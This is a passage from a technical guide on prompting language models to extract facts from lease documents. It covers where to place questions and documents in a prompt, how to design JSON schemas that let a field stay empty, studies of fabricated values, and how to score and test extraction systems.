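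*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models, using 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly better at the two ends. DeepSeek's results varied less by position when it reasoned before answering. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

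With 500 questions per language, a gap of 2 points is ten questions, and chance alone would produce a small gap between the best and worst of five positions. The large models may therefore have almost no position bias left on this task. But Li and colleagues filled the prompt with randomly chosen documents, whereas Liu and colleagues used the passages that best matched the question without answering it. The easier filler could explain part of the improvement.

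There are two explanations for the original pattern. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the models' architecture, which gives tokens in the middle less influence on the output even before training, and finds that the dip deepens during the first 100 training steps. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute it to what models have to recall during training. In their experiments, training on a task that required recalling early material produced an advantage for the beginning, training on one weighted towards recent material produced an advantage for the end, and training on both produced the full pattern. Both explanations could be right, since training can strengthen or weaken a bias that comes from the architecture.

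When a large model reads a lease file, where information appears in the prompt is now a minor concern. Putting the signed lease first or last does no harm, but Chroma's result with shuffled sentences does not justify rearranging the clauses inside it.

### Where to put the question

Most current models process each token using only the tokens before it, so if the question comes last, the model processes the whole lease without it. Putting the question first avoids this, but the question may then be 100,000 tokens away when the model starts to answer.

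Liu and colleagues tested putting the question both before and after the text. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 a list of 300 pairs of random codes and asked it to return the partner of a given code. Its accuracy was 45.6 percent at the worst position in the list when the question came only at the end, but it made no errors when the question came at both ends. The second copy made little difference with Wikipedia passages. Repeating the question seems to help most when it contains the exact string to look for, such as a clause number.

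Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved school arithmetic problems from the end of the prompt to the middle and changed the text around them, with 50 problems per condition.

When the prompt included about 64,000 tokens of other solved problems, the accuracy of MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96 to 8 percent. Of four newer models, three stayed within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and length. With unrelated news and encyclopedia text, most of the five older models lost almost no accuracy.

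Among those five, 76 percent of the errors with the problem in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, which means the model had often solved the wrong one. A person given hundreds of unanswered questions might also answer the last one, so the large losses show that a prompt has to make clear which question to answer, and they are weaker evidence about reading ability. Adding a copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, two older models still fell 10 and 12 points short.

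Developers' advice is firmer than this evidence. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents at the top of inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, above the question, instructions and examples. It says this improves performance for all models but gives no figure. An earlier version said that putting the question at the end could improve responses "by up to 30% in tests", but it gave only this best-case figure and did not describe the tests.

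OpenAI advises putting instructions at the beginning. The two recommendations conflict only if the instructions can appear just once. A user can start with a short rule, such as "Answer only from the documents below", then give the documents, and end with the question and the rule repeated. Experiments with GPT-3.5 and with arithmetic problems buried in other text give some support for ending with the question, but none of these studies compares the complete arrangements on current models.

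### How many instructions, and where

In a separate experiment, Eliav measured how many rules a model can follow at once. The models had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always included: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed all of their rules.

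| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Perfect compliance was at or close to zero by 80 rules in every format, and was zero at 120 and 160. The measure is strict, because an essay that misses one word out of 80 counts as a failure. Some decline is also expected even if the rules get no harder to follow. If a model follows ten rules perfectly 93.8 percent of the time, and each additional rule is equally hard and independent of the others, it should follow 40 perfectly 0.938⁴, or 77 percent, of the time. Claude Sonnet did so 23.8 percent of the time, so the rules also became harder to follow as their number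 grew.

Fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is an unusual task because the words must share the same few sentences. Field definitions for a lease don't have that constraint, so Eliav's suggestion to redesign a prompt at about 40 instructions is a rough warning for extraction. Eliav has not yet tested whether splitting the rules across several requests helps, but this is easy to try with a lease, for example by asking for the payments in one request and the dates in another.

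Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but fell by 8.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. Claude Sonnet showed no clear change. The 1.8-point drop may be due to chance, because it looks significant only if each rule is treated as an independent test, even though up to 160 rules applied to the same essay.

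With 160 rules, switching between Markdown and plain lines changed the scores of four models by at most 2.1 points, while Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain lines. The largest effect of format appeared with 40 rules, when Gemini scored 18 points lower with prose than with plain lines. Eliav found that many of the failed replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's own rule-checking. An average over all five models would hide a malfunction like this, so it helps to read some of the replies after changing a prompt's format.

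### Labels that add information

All four versions of the Flat 3 record contain the same facts, and studies of formatting deliberately hold the facts constant. In real files, however, changes to the layout often add or remove facts. For example, the line "Unsigned draft, January 2026" above a document may give the model information that the text below lacks, while putting the word "Rent" in bold adds no facts.

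If deleting a mark would leave a careful reader unable to answer the question, the mark carries information and has to stay. Column headings pass this test because without them "1,450" and "2,000" could be the rent and the deposit in either order. The boundary between two leases on the same standard form also passes, since a rent clause may not repeat the flat's number. Software that converts PDF files to text can lose both headings and boundaries, so the converted text needs checking before anyone worries about Markdown.

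In the secret-code test by Ghaffari and colleagues, a label alone kept a small model from picking the wrong number. That is better evidence for informative labels than any of these studies offers for a particular markup. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides both recommend using tags to separate the parts of a prompt, but neither cites an experiment. Anthropic's example also puts a source name inside each document's tags, and that name may well be more useful than the tags themselves.

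A layout for the lease file could look like this:

```
Answer only from the documents below. The question follows them.

DOCUMENT 1
Source: lease_flat_3.pdf
Status: signed lease, in force from 1 March 2026
[text of the lease]
END OF DOCUMENT 1

DOCUMENT 2
Source: landlord's letter of 4 May 2026
Status: proposed change, no record that the tenant agreed
[text of the letter]
END OF DOCUMENT 2

Question: What is the monthly rent for Flat 3 under the signed
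lease? Answer only from the documents above and name the one
you used.
```

The status lines matter most. If the letter proposes a rent of £1,500, they let the model report £1,450 without guessing. The boundary lines separate the two texts, though tags would do that equally well, and the capital letters are only decorative.

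## Designing an output form in which a field can stay empty

A program that stores the results for a thousand leases needs every value in a fixed place, so developers usually ask the model to fill in a form instead of writing prose. In prose, the model can write "The lease doesn't give the service charge", but if the form has no way to record a missing fact, the model has to invent a value or give an answer that doesn't fit the form.

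### How software enforces a form

Most of these forms use JSON. A developer can get a JSON form from a model in three ways:

- Describe the schema in the prompt. The model usually follows it, but it can leave out a field, add a comment or reply in prose.
- Turn on a provider's JSON mode. The output is then valid JSON, but it may have the wrong fields.
- Use constrained decoding, which lets the model produce only tokens that fit the schema.

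OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* recommends enforcing the schema instead of using JSON mode when a model supports both. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes how the company's software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may come next.

In constrained decoding, before picking each token, the software finds which tokens could continue a valid form, rules out the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

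Suppose a form has a field for a customer's mood that permits only "positive", "negative" and "mixed". The model gives "unknown" a probability of 90 percent, "negative" 6, "mixed" 3 and "positive" 1. (For simplicity, each word is one token.) Once the software rules out "unknown", the probabilities become 60 percent for "negative", 30 for "mixed" and 10 for "positive". The output will contain one of these three words and won't show that "unknown" had a probability of 90 percent.

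A valid form can still be wrong. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models extract data from 35 PDF documents. For one type of document, 90 percent of the outputs were valid, but the pass rate for their contents was 12.5 percent.

### One support ticket, two schemas

Imagine a support ticket for a phone call that nobody transcribed. This schema asks for the customer's mood:

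```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["customer_sentiment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word "enum" introduces a closed list of permitted values, none of which is correct for this ticket. Changing one line adds an escape value:

```
"enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed", "insufficient_evidence"]
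```

A required field can still stay empty, because "required" means only that its name must appear in the output. OpenAI makes developers mark every field as required when they enforce a schema, so they let a field stay empty by permitting null, JSON's marker for no value. The risk comes from required fields that allow neither null nor another value meaning "no answer". OpenAI warns in its guide that the model always tries to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it.

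### The same question in three forms

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting to 40 social media posts. They received counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. They answered in prose, in a JSON form with an escape value for every field, or in a form with required fields and no escape values. Any specific claim about the replies was a fabrication, so a program could score the forms. A language model scored the prose.

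The table gives the percentage of answers with fabrications. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Claude Opus had 53 for each form.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
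| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The effect of the form is clearest in GPT-5.5. When it answered in prose, it almost always reported that there were no replies to read, but when it filled in the form without escape values, it always gave a sentiment. In one case it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

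Ten of the 13 models fabricated every time in that form. Nine of the ten were open-weight models that had already fabricated in 65 to 100 percent of their prose answers, so for most of them the form raised the rate only slightly. Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination rests mainly on the result for GPT-5.5.

An escape value stopped GPT-5.5 from fabricating, but Sonnet still fabricated 90 percent of the time when one was available. Among the nine open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B avoided fabricating in 40 percent of its trials, so Usman slightly exaggerates in writing that all nine ignored the escape values.

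These models saw the schema only in the prompt, so their output could have departed from it. Usman therefore repeated the test on five open-weight models with constrained decoding, and they fabricated 98 to 100 percent of the time whether or not the schema permitted an escape value. In the 200 trials that permitted one, no model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction, although 12 outputs used it for the level of controversy. Usman concludes that the models avoid the escape value when using it would mean giving no answer. The 12 outputs show that the models could produce it, but the results don't establish why they so rarely did.

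Instructing a model not to guess may not help either. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut fabrication in prose from 39 to 4 percent. In the form without escape values, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4 stopped fabricating and entered null in every field, while Opus mostly avoided fabricating even without the instruction. Usman ran only ten trials per model with the instruction.

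No valid output could have followed that instruction, because the schema had no value for missing evidence. Phi-4 returned nulls, which violated the schema, and constrained decoding would have blocked them. Usman does not report testing the instruction with an escape value. Combining them would remove the contradiction and might help models that don't use an escape value when its purpose isn't explained.

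### Closed lists, free text and refusals

A second test used 20 support tickets that included details such as the call's length and priority, but also a note that nobody had transcribed the audio. GPT-5.5 invented information in every form without escape values, and what it invented depended on the field. It invented nothing when it answered in prose or when the form had escape values.

| Field | Type | Tickets with an invented value, out of 20 |
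| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's sentiment | One value from a closed list | 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum number of entries | 3 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 |

A model can write a disclaimer in a text field, as GPT-5.5 did with "no quote available", but not in a closed list. Usman also warns about lists with a minimum length, but these were much less of a problem, since GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints on 17 of the 20 tickets.

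The ticket's content may be part of the explanation, along with the type of field. The ticket was marked as high priority and came from someone who had already called three times, which gives some reason to guess "frustrated" but no reason to invent the customer's exact words. Asking for the sentiment as free text would distinguish the two explanations, but Usman reports no such test.

Null is also safer than a disclaimer in a text field, because a program may store "no quote available" as something the customer said.

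The three Claude models invented nothing about the customer. With the form that had no escape values, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose on all 20 tickets. Opus returned valid JSON with its own fields, in which it set the status to "insufficient_data" and gave a reason. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals depended on the evidence.

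These replies are honest, but they can break a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each uses the previous one's output. A program that looks for "customer_sentiment" and finds a paragraph of prose will stop with an error or lose the record, unless a developer has planned for this. Opus's version is easier to handle because code can at least read the status and reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signal refusals made on safety grounds. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic gives "refusal" as the stop reason but returns a success status code, so code that checks only for failed requests will miss it. Neither company's guide says that a lack of evidence triggers these signals. Constrained decoding would also have prevented the prose replies and the fields that Opus added, but Usman did not test whether the Claude models would then have fabricated information.

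All the inputs were synthetic and in English, and they covered only two subjects. The samples were also small, so finding no fabrications in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 9 percent. Sonnet's results varied widely by subject. It fabricated a crowd's reaction in 90 percent of the forms and a customer's reaction in none, so a lease form needs its own test.

The same problem also occurs in extraction systems. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of publications up to 2024, describes models that made up the number of participants in a clinical trial. *SLIDERS* (2026), which presents a system that collects evidence from research papers, found that a model may invent a plausible value when a passage contains no evidence, because the format requires the model to fill in the field. The system first has the model decide whether a passage contains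 relevant evidence, and skips extraction if the model finds none. This decision can also be wrong, like the sufficiency checks described earlier.

### Accuracy when the answer is in the text

A form could also make models worse at questions they can otherwise answer, because they have to reason and follow the format at the same time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open-weight models answered mathematics, science and logic questions freely, with a prompt that requested a format such as JSON, and with the same prompt plus constrained decoding, which enforces the format.

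Requesting the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone produced a significant change. Better decoding software could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no points on average from the request, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Enforcing a format other than JSON could still lower scores sharply. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the mathematics questions with enforced XML, another notation for labelled data.

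Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a form mainly harms models that are near the limit of their ability. The models attempted 100 hard mathematics problems under three prompts. One let them answer freely, another required a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer, and the third asked for the same details in prose. The table gives the average percentage correct over three runs.

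| Model | Free answer | Detailed prose | Long JSON form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Most of Haiku's loss came from a 2,048-token limit on its answers, which 49 percent of its forms reached. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's score rose to 84.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini never reached the original limit, and raising it hardly changed the model's score, so GPT-4o-mini's result is better evidence that the form itself can interfere with reasoning.

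The result for Sonnet is less reliable than it looks. In a related test, Sonnet first scored 93 percent with the long form, then 60 and 63 percent in later repeats, while its other scores held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, but the form may also have played a part, since only the long-form score fell. Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems. Its score fell from 96.2 percent to 91.0 percent with JSON, but the difference could be due to chance.

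Using a form cost Haiku no accuracy in Lee and colleagues' study but lowered its score by 36 points in Fan's. The length of the form and the token limit can explain most of this difference. Lee and colleagues asked only for the reasoning and the answer. When Fan used a similarly short form, Haiku scored 90 percent, compared with 86 percent without a form.

A form can also be too short. When the form had only a field for the final answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 56 to 17 percent because there was no room for intermediate reasoning.

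### Answering first and formatting second

Both studies recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely before it filled in the form. Lee and colleagues used two requests, one to get the answer and another to convert it into the form. This was significantly more accurate than a single request in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. Letting a model reason before it wrote the form helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11.

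When Fan asked for the reasoning and then the JSON in one reply, Haiku's accuracy rose from 54 to 82 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 37 to 57 percent. With free-form answers, they scored 89 and 60 percent, respectively.

Lee and colleagues point out that simple extraction may benefit less because it needs little reasoning. The closest evidence comes from *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which had models extract data from images such as charts and scanned documents. Six OpenAI and Google models scored 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points lower on field accuracy with the provider's enforced mode than with the schema in the prompt. This suggests that enforcement slightly reduces accuracy, though the effect could differ for plain text.

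A model can probably enter a lease's rent directly into the form. If the break date depends on several clauses, it is worth trying two requests. The first could ask for the date, the clauses it comes from and anything that is missing, and the second could tell the model to copy that answer into the form without adding to it. The form still needs to allow a value such as "not stated", or the model can invent a date in the second step even if it found none in the first.

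### What a required quotation can do

In *BatteryLake* (2026), a system that collects data on how batteries age, each field holds either a value or a mark for "not stated". Each value must come with a word-for-word quote from the source that entails it. Software can search the source to confirm that the quote is there, but deciding whether the quote entails the value usually takes judgement.

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) describes such a check on satellite test records. A program searched for each quote, compared its numbers and units with the extracted value, and replaced values that failed with null. This check and rules for particular fields turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, but the extraction also found fewer of the true facts. One value, 65 g, passed the general check because the quoted sentence contained that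 figure, so a rule written for that field was needed to remove it.

*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects traits of plants and animals, also distinguishes whether a quote exists from whether it supports the value. Its author checked by hand whether quotes supported their values in a sample of 100 rows, half rated high confidence and half medium. Checking a similar sample of lease records would show how often a genuine quote accompanies the wrong rent.

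A value with a poor quote can still be correct. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models support their answers to clinical questions with quotes, and Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported only 37.1 percent of its claims. When another model searched the sections Opus had read for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1 percent. Deleting every value with an inadequate quote would discard many correct ones, so a second search or a human check should come first.

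There is little evidence that asking for quotes stops models from inventing values. In the satellite study, one wrong value disappeared when the prompt required quotes, but the same field also changed between identical requests, so the researchers do not attribute the change to the quotes. In Usman's tests, open-weight models invented reactions to quote, and GPT-5.5 invented a mood and wrote "no quote available" in the same form. That form did not ask for a quote supporting the mood, so this is not a direct test. But a program that accepted a mood only with a supporting passage from the ticket would have rejected both kinds of answer.

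Anthropic's tool for linking statements to source passages does not work with its enforced JSON output, and a prompt that asks for JSON alone may produce few citations or none. Anthropic's *Citations* suggests asking for one line per field, such as "rent: £1,450", and building the form in code. The code then has to check that each field has a value and a citation, because the tool guarantees neither.

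### A form for the lease

Suppose a lease lets the tenant leave early "on the date in Schedule 2", but nobody supplied the schedule. The record for the break date could look like this:

```
"break_date": {
  "quote": "The Tenant may end this lease on the date in Schedule 2",
  "status": "not_stated",
  "value": null
}
```

The status comes from a closed list: stated, calculated, not stated, not applicable or conflicting. These rules explain the design:

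- Permit an escape value in every field that the source may not settle. This took GPT-5.5 from fabricating every time to never, but Sonnet and most of the open-weight models gained little, so check that the chosen model uses it.
- Separate "not stated" from "not applicable". The example lease has no break clause, so its break date is not applicable. In the lease above, the date exists in a missing schedule, and someone should look for it. A bare null would hide the difference. None of these studies tests whether models apply the two labels reliably.
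- Explain when to leave a value empty. The extraction instructions in *ReviewPilot* (2026) tell the model to read the whole source before it decides that something is missing. They permit values that necessarily follow from the source, which would include an end date calculated from the start date and the term.
- Do not force a guess. Let lists be empty, and avoid defaults. Anthropic suggests making fields required and having the model supply a reasonable default, to keep the schema simple. That may suit a display setting, but a default notice period of two months would be a fabrication.
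- Put the quote before the value, so that the model has the evidence in its context when it writes the value. OpenAI's software keeps the fields in the schema's order, while Anthropic's puts required fields first, so mark them all as required. This order is an inference from the results on reasoning before formatting, and these studies don't test it directly.
- Keep the form short. None of the models tested by Ferguson and colleagues produced valid output for a schema with 369 fields. Anthropic also allows at most 16 fields per request that accept more than one type, such as text or null. The record above uses two of them, so a request has room for eight such records.
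- Store refusals, unfinished outputs and failed quote checks under their own labels. If they all became null, a lease that the model never finished processing would look the same in the database as one that states no service charge.

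## Testing a prompt for invented and missed facts

Once a form has a "not stated" value, a tester can count how often the model fills in a field when the lease doesn't give the answer, and how often it marks a field "not stated" when the lease does. The tester needs leases for which the correct entry in every field is already known, including the fields that should be marked "not stated".

### Building the test set

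The surest way to know the correct entries is to write them before the documents. RIKER, the benchmark described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026), does this by generating its documents from a database. The database records which clauses each lease has and which it lacks, so testers know for which leases the question "What is the pet deposit?" has an answer. Questions about people who don't exist use spare names from the same list as the names in the documents, so a model can't spot these questions by an odd name.

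A tester can do something similar with a real lease that has a break clause, by making four versions:

- the lease alone;
- the lease followed by 50 pages of unrelated text;
- the lease followed by 50 pages of leases for other flats;
- the lease alone, with its headings removed.

Each version needs one copy with the break clause and one without, which makes eight documents. The correct answer is the same date for the four with the clause and "none stated" for the four without it. Extra text might make a model miss the date when the clause is present and invent one when it is absent, and only the copies without the clause can reveal the invention. Deleting the clause takes some care, because a notice clause elsewhere may still mention "the Break Date" and so imply that one exists.

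The questions have to stay the same across versions too, since new questions may be harder. For this reason, Eliav asked the same 20 questions at every length. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), of the software company LlamaIndex, applied the same principle to image quality in their benchmark *ExtractBench*. They turned 38 documents into poor scans and kept the same expected values, so any drop in the score comes from the scanning.

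A test also has to catch a model that refuses everything. Usman included control posts with three real replies that all leaned the same way, and a model lost credit if it still reported insufficient evidence.

The answer key can be wrong as well. *Padding to k* (2026) cites earlier work that tested GPT-4 on four extraction tasks, where 11.7 to 48.5 percent of the model's counted errors were phrases that the annotators had not marked. No more than 4.3 percent of the counted errors were phrases that did not occur in the text. Some of the unmarked phrases were presumably correct, so the key understated the model's precision.

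For real documents, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues ran several extraction systems and put the values on which all of them agreed into a draft key. Where the systems disagreed, reviewers checked whether the field's description allowed more than one reading. If it did, they rewrote the description and ran the systems again. This saves a lot of labour, but the systems can all make the same mistake, so someone building a key for leases this way should check a sample of the agreed values by hand, especially fields that every system left blank.

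### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 fields, of which the leases answer 800 and leave 200 blank. Two invented systems fill in the form.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered in the lease: right | 720 | 790 |
| Answered in the lease: wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Answered in the lease: left empty | 50 | 0 |
| Blank in the lease: left empty | 180 | 110 |
| Blank in the lease: filled | 20 | 90 |
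| Accuracy over all fields | 90% | 90% |
| Fabrication rate on blank fields | 10% | 45% |
| Precision | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| F1 | 91.7% | 93.5% |

Both systems handle 900 fields correctly, but System B invents a value for nearly half of the blanks.

Precision is the share of returned values that are correct. System A returned 720 + 30 + 20 = 770 values, so its precision is 720/770. Recall is the share of the lease's facts that the system returned correctly, which is 720/800 for System A.

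Recall excludes blank fields, so a system could invent values for all 200 of them without lowering its recall. A system that returned one correct value and left everything else empty would have perfect precision, because precision doesn't count omissions. Precision also doesn't distinguish between invented values and values taken from the wrong line.

Precision also depends on how many blanks the test contains. If the leases had only 20 blank fields and System B filled 9 of them, its fabrication rate would still be 45 percent, but its precision would rise from 88.8 to 97.7 percent. F1, which combines precision and recall, ranks System B higher here. The five counts at the top of the table are therefore worth reporting alongside any summary score.

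Which system is better depends on what happens to the output. A reviewer can find System A's 50 omissions by checking its 230 empty fields, but would have to check all 890 of System B's filled fields to find its 90 inventions, because they look like the other entries.

### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Two unrelated benchmarks are called *ExtractBench*. One is from LlamaIndex, and the other, by Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI, contains 35 PDF documents. They score empty fields differently.

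| What the model does | Contextual AI | LlamaIndex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out a field that has a value in the source | Omission | Error in both precision and recall |
| Fills a field that is blank in the source | Hallucination | Error in both precision and recall |
| Leaves a field out instead of entering null | Treated as a separate state from null | Treated as null |
| Returns too few records in a list | Lower recall | Lower recall |
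| Returns extra records in a list | Lower precision | Lower precision |

LlamaIndex's scoring gives credit when a system correctly returns null for a blank field, but it counts every single-value field towards both precision and recall. Systems A and B would therefore both score 90 percent on each measure, and the scores would not show the difference in how much they fabricate. Contextual AI's scoring labels omissions and hallucinations separately, although its main results combine them into one pass rate.

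That pass rate was 4.6 percent across six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 6.9 percent. These figures are a poor measure of how well the models extract facts, because every field in an output counted as a failure if the output was not valid JSON, and 84 percent of the fields came from a 369-field schema that no model completed. Without that schema, the pass rate was 28.0 percent. Among valid outputs it was 72.9 percent, though those probably came from the easier documents.

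Other failures had even less to do with extraction. Both Claude models scored zero on the credit agreements because Anthropic's service rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. The pass rate on sports results was low partly because the scoring of nested lists penalised structural differences even when most of the values were right. A tester should therefore record "no usable output" separately from wrong values, and look at a few failures before believing a low score.

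LlamaIndex tested 14 systems on 370 documents in June and July 2026. The table gives F1 scores in percent for five of them. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which can inspect the file and write programs to process it.

| System | All documents | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Dense documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 95.4 |
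| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8 | 87.9 | 27.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.9 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 76.4 |

LlamaExtract is LlamaIndex's own product, so its first place needs independent confirmation. Only 20 documents had more than 50 pages, so the scores for that group are rough. Still, Gemini's fall from 87.9 to 27.9 is too large to be chance. On long documents, systems lost points mostly on recall, because they stopped partway through a long list and left out whole records.

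Dense documents are mostly forms with many labels and blanks. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe inventing a value for a blank field as the typical failure on these documents, but the scores also reflect missed checkboxes, mislabelled fields and very large schemas, so Claude Code's lower score does not show that it invented more. To measure fabrication, a user has to check the outputs and count the blank fields that the model filled. Neither benchmark's results include a GPT-6 model.

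### RIKER and the Book of Veyra

Every model fabricated in RIKER and none did in Eliav's Book of Veyra study, but the two tests differ in almost every way, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | RIKER | Book of Veyra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 35 open-weight models available by late 2025 | Three commercial and two open-weight models, most of them newer |
| Text | Leases, sales reports and staff evaluations in varied wording | Short records of invented star systems, guilds and creatures |
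| Questions without an answer | About people or things that don't exist, or details that a document lacks | About details never given for something in the text |
| Reply that counts as correct | "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent | Declining to answer |
| Temperature | 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 | Each provider's default |
| Fabrication | 1.19% for the best model at 32,000 tokens, about 25% for the median | 0 of 5,760 answers |

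Neither study tests why the results differ, so the following explanations are conjecture.

Newer models may fabricate less. The Book of Veyra results include two open-weight Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, so commercial training can't be the whole explanation. Older Qwen models of similar size fabricated on more than 20 percent of RIKER's probes at 32,000 tokens. Improvement between generations or an easier test in the Book of Veyra could explain the difference equally well.

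A missing fact may be easier to notice in the Book of Veyra's records, because each entity has a short, fixed set of attributes and a model that finds the right entry can check all of it at once. A lease spreads its information over several pages, and an optional clause could be anywhere in it.

The prompts may also matter. RIKER's questions carry format instructions such as "Reply with only the number", which could nudge a model towards giving a number, as a form without an escape value does. In the Book of Veyra study, many of Claude Sonnet's refusals were just the words "insufficient information". Perhaps the prompt offered that phrase as a permitted answer, which would have made abstaining easier.

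Scoring could widen the gap further. Both studies use programs to mark answers. A program that checks for "Unknown" might count an oddly worded abstention as a fabrication, whereas the Book of Veyra's scoring gives credit even to a model that refuses every question.

Running the same model on both papers' question sets, then swapping the answer instructions, would resolve much of the disagreement. Until someone does this, users can learn more by testing their prompts on 200 blank fields from their own leases than by choosing between the two papers.

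### Sampling error

In Roig's first RIKER study, GLM 4.5 also had a fabrication rate of zero at 32,000 tokens, on about 11 probes asked eight times each. In Roig's later, larger study, the same model's lowest rate was 1.19 percent. A small test can easily miss a rare error, so the model need not have changed between the studies.

The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates that a count is compatible with. When a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is

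3.84 / (*n* + 3.84).

For 40 trials the upper limit is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8 percent, so a model that fabricates nothing on 40 blank fields could still fabricate on about one blank in 11. The limit falls to 3.7 percent with 100 trials and to 1 percent with about 380. For System A's 20 fabrications in 200 blanks, the interval runs from 7 to 15 percent, and for System B's 90 it runs from 38 to 52 percent. The intervals do not overlap, so we can be confident that System B fabricates more often.

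The formula assumes that trials are independent, but repeated answers to the same question aren't. The 5,760 answers in the Book of Veyra study came from only about 120 questions. If every answer were independent, the upper limit would be 0.07 percent. If all the answers to a question always agreed, only the 120 questions would count, and the limit would be 3.1 percent. The actual limit is somewhere between the two. Similarly, 200 blank fields from ten leases on one landlord's standard form provide much less evidence than 200 from different landlords' leases.

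### Repeated runs and temperature

Megahed and colleagues treat an extraction system as a measuring instrument. They ask whether its results are correct, whether the same model gives the same result again (repeatability), and whether a different model gives the same result (reproducibility). Running the same test several times measures repeatability, but it doesn't replace testing on new documents.

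The variation remains even at temperature 0. Roig ran Qwen3 235B-A22B at that setting on two servers with the same type of hardware, and it fabricated on 24.0 percent of the probes on one and 21.6 percent on the other. If fabrication falls by two points in a single run with a new prompt, the drop may therefore be due to this variation rather than the prompt.

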